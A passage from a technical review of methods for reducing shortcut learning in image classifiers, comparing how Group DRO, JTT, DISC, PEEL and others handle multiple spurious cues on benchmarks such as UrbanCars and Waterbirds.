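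UrbanCars was built for this purpose. The background and a nearby object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently, so both cues mislead in only 0.25% of the images, or about 20 of the 8,000. The table shows how many percentage points each method's accuracy falls when one or both cues mislead, compared with its own accuracy on images with the training set's mix of cues.

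| Method | Cue labels used in training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| JTT, first model trained for 1 epoch | None | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for 2 epochs | None | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
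| DebiAN | None | −14.9 | −10.5 | −69.0 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None, but needs the types of cue | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With labels for the background only, Group DRO nearly eliminated the reliance on backgrounds but more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by misleading objects. With labels for the object only, the reverse happened. Concept DRO would have the same problem if its user suspected only one of the two cues.

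Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this can happen even if the network puts no extra weight on the second cue. In a simplified linear model, a cue that agrees with the label with probability $p$ has the strength

$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each cue adds its strength to the correct class's score if it agrees with the label and subtracts it if it points to the wrong class. The classifier is right when the total score is positive. Balancing a cue in training sets its strength to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

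For example, suppose a cat's core features agree with the label 80% of the time, beds 95% and curtains 88%. Their strengths are then about 1.4, 2.9 and 2.0. The table gives the total for images in which the core features are intact.

| Misleading cues | Ordinary training | Beds balanced | Both balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Bed | 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Curtain | 2.3 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
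| Both | −3.5 | −0.6 | 1.4 |

Before the beds were balanced, the classifier got images with a misleading curtain right because the bed outweighed the curtain. Balancing the beds removes that accidental support, so the classifier now gets these images wrong. Yet the lowest total in the column rises from −3.5 to −0.6. Alavi proves that, in the model, balancing another cue can lower accuracy on particular groups but never on the worst one.

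Khani and Liang's examples work differently, since the weight on the remaining spurious feature itself grows. Both effects could occur in a real network.

Alavi found the predicted pattern in photographs, using a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. Balancing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Balancing both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

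Worst-group accuracy can therefore hide the trade, and a test set with a single known cue can't reveal it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes a similar criticism: the usual evaluations check whether a model avoids a known shortcut, but not whether it uses meaningful features instead. The standard Waterbirds test would not detect that a network had switched from backgrounds to another cue if that cue still worked on the test images.

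### Whether repeated scoring solves the problem

DISC recomputes its scores in every pass, so it can respond if "curtain" becomes a problem after the network's reliance on "bed" has fallen. This is useful because reliance on different cues can shift quickly during training. In Li and colleagues' results for the first epoch of ordinary training on UrbanCars, the network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After the second epoch, both figures were about 71%. A method that checks for shortcuts only once will therefore tend to find whichever cue is dominant at that point. In the two JTT rows of the table, changing the length of the first model's training by one epoch reversed which shortcut got worse.

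In Wu and colleagues' ablation, repeated scoring beat fixed scores by 8.0 points on ISIC, 4.3 on both FMoW and MetaShift, and 2.2 on Waterbirds. The difference was largest on ISIC, which is encouraging because ISIC has seven known artefacts. But the ISIC result is an average over all the artefacts, so it doesn't show whether reliance on any one of them increased. The difference may also just reflect poor fixed scores. Neither Li and colleagues nor Alavi tested DISC, and Wu and colleagues did not test it on UrbanCars.

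Of the methods compared on UrbanCars, DebiAN comes closest to DISC's updating, because it keeps training its bias-finding model alongside the classifier. It did almost exactly as badly as ERM. Updating during training is evidently not enough if the updated search still misses the cues.

Alavi's method, PEEL, provides better evidence for repeated discovery. It applies each available edit to the images, such as a new background, and measures how much the network's output changes. It then checks a sample of the edited images to make sure the object is still there, retrains on the edits that had an effect, and repeats the process until none do. In the linear model, this finds shortcuts in order of strength and doesn't stop until it has covered them all.

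PEEL also worked in a deep network. Alavi trained a classifier on small pictures of cats and dogs with four added cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. With ERM, worst-group accuracy was zero. PEEL found all four cues in every run and reached 71.3%, about the same as training with the right edits from the start (70.9%).

DISC lacks two things that PEEL has in this experiment. The first is a direct test of whether the network uses a cue. DISC instead looks for variation between clusters, which it makes only once. Suppose the clusters on UrbanCars separated the backgrounds but not the objects, and let "fireplug" stand for all urban objects. Fireplugs would then accompany 95% of urban cars and 5% of country cars in every environment. For an untrained network with balanced classes, the score for "fireplug" would be 0.225 in each environment, so the concept's sensitivity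 would be zero. Recomputing the scores wouldn't help, because the clusters would still not differ in their objects. The clusters might separate both cues, since the ERM network uses both, but this isn't guaranteed.

The second is a set of exact edits. PEEL could replace the whole background or remove the watermark cleanly, whereas DISC lays a faded picture over the whole image. When Alavi let an image generator produce the edits, worst-group accuracy fell from 94.1% to 72.0% on UrbanCars and from 93.5% to 80.0% on the standard Waterbirds. ERM scored 20.0% and 74.1%, respectively. Only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the checks had changed the type of background. Alavi concludes that the image editor limits the results more than the discovery of shortcuts does, and the same may well be true of DISC's blending.

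In these experiments, using random edits from the library on the Waterbirds version with watermarks gave 76.3%, and using selected edits gave 98.2%, so selection accounted for about 70% of the gain over ERM. That share is far larger than in DISC's Waterbirds results, but the library included a harmful edit that swapped the bird while keeping the old label. In a text task with 12 kinds of rewriting, using all of them equally scored 64.7%, slightly better than any selection. Selection seems to matter most when the library has many useless or harmful entries, which is consistent with the difference between DISC's results on MetaShift, where its list was long, and on Waterbirds, where it was short.

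Other methods have improved results on UrbanCars without labels for the cues. *Sebra* (2025) reports accuracy drops of 6.5 points for misleading backgrounds, 7.8 for misleading objects and 17.3 for both. Its accuracy when both cues mislead works out to 75.2%, the same as for Group DRO with labels for both. Last Layer Ensemble reaches 90.8%. It trains a separate last layer for each kind of augmentation, because augmentations against different cues can interfere with each other, but the user has to specify the kinds of cue in advance.

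Asking a language model to name the cue may not be a safe substitute. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), every method that got its attribute from a language model did worse on UrbanCars than a linear classifier with no debiasing. A likely reason is that UrbanCars has two spurious cues, and correcting for only the one named leaves the other in place.

DISC can only choose concepts from its bank, however often it recomputes its scores. Alavi tested the effect of an incomplete library by adding four more cues to the cat and dog pictures and balancing only the original four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the new cues were misleading.

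Li and colleagues found a natural cue of this kind in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and a ResNet-50 learned to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to all test images lowered the network's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures made the network rely on the watermark slightly more. DISC's bank has 53 textures but no entry for watermarks or lettering, so DISC could repeat the same mistake on these images.
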